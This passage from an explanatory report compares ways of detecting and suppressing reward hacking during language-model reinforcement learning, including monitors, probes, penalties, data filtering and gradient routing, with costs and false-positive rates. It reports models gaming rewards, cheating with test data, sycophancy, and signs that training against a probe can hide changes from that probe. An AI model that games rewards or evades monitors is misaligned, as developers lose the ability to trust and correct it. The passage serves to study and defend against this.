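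In Countdown-Code, the filter has to check about 16,000 solutions, while in a single 400-step run by Wong and colleagues, the monitor has to score all 102,400 rollouts. Their judges had between 235 billion and 1 trillion parameters, while the model in training had 4 billion. A developer training its most capable model has no judge with a comparable advantage.

Each of those runs took about 8 to 12 hours on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Collecting hacks from three unmonitored runs to train a specialised probe therefore takes another 24 to 36 hours, about three times as long as the run the probe is meant to protect.

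Projection itself needs little computation. With K trusted directions, it takes about 4K operations per weight for each update. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so using 10 directions adds about as much computation to each update as training on seven more tokens. Finding the directions takes more work, because the developer has to obtain clean examples, train on them and decompose the resulting weight changes.

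Routing also adds little to the size of the model. GRAFT's two adapters together are about 1.2% of the size of the 135-million-parameter model and 0.4% of the size of the 32-billion-parameter one. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments, anchor rollouts increased the number of samples by about 6%. The larger drawback is that a model can lose skill when the developer removes the forget adapter.

The number of honest rollouts a method loses depends heavily on the monitor. Suppose 26 of the 256 rollouts in a batch are hacks. At the rates Wong and colleagues measured on their programming benchmark, the judge Kimi K2.5 would flag about 23 hacks and 11 honest rollouts. The probe trained on unrelated deception, at its loosest setting, would also flag about 23 hacks, but it would flag 91 honest rollouts. In this example, a better monitor would therefore save more honest rollouts than most changes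 to how the developer acts on the flags.

When a monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, screening discards it from only one update, since the model can produce a similar one later. Dataset filtering removes it permanently unless the developer collects a replacement. The other methods keep it in training, but a penalty may push the model away from it, and with routing, ablation may remove what the model learned from it.

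### Which methods can work together

A developer can clean the imitation data and still use any of the other methods during reinforcement learning, but it's unclear how much each would then add. Ward and colleagues deliberately reproduced the contaminated imitation stage in Countdown-Code because it made the model explore hacks more consistently. Their main result therefore comes from a model that had already seen demonstrations of hacking, and doesn't show whether GRAFT would help a model trained on clean imitation data.

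Penalties and routing are harder to combine, even with a separate monitor for each. Ward and colleagues say the choice between using a given monitor for a penalty or for routing depends on whether the risk of the model exploiting the monitor outweighs the more effective learning a penalty can provide. But if a penalty eliminates the hacks it detects, the forget adapter can't learn from them, and those hacks no longer reduce the model's incentive to look for others. The routing monitor therefore has to catch a good share of the hacks that remain.

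A developer could also train against one probe and use a distant one to check for hidden changes in the model's representations. Wong and colleagues applied a penalty using a probe at layer 22 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers and tracked four more probes at other layers. Training lowered the scores substantially at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, left them unchanged at layer 9, and slightly raised them at layers 27 and 35. Checking with a distant probe wouldn't remove shared blind spots, because all five probes were trained on the same data.

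Easier problems work well with both approaches. Wong and colleagues used them alongside screening and penalties, and Ward and colleagues suggest using easier environments as anchors for routing if a developer can verify that the environments have no loopholes. The anchor task would then give the retain adapter frequent honest successes even when the target task has few.

### What developers disclose about production training

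OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence of reward hacking in their own models. Wong and colleagues cite OpenAI's accounts of sycophancy and of a model's fascination with goblins. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that a model cheated on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. Ward and colleagues cite six system cards from the two companies, from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Mythos Preview, as evidence that recent models hack. Both papers cite these documents only as evidence of hacking, so the citations don't show whether either company filters, penalises or routes flagged rollouts.

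Xiaomi's technical report on MiMo-V2.6 is more specific, because it describes giving confirmed hacks zero reward, which is a form of penalty. One developer's account can't show how common this practice is. That would require systematically reading other companies' system cards and technical reports.

Gradient routing is further from documented use at that scale. Ward and colleagues believe their experiments are the largest to use it, since earlier work used models of at most 5 billion parameters. Wong and colleagues hope developers will apply their recommendations to production-scale training, but say the interventions first need to be tested in production environments, where hacks are likely to be more varied and harder to define.
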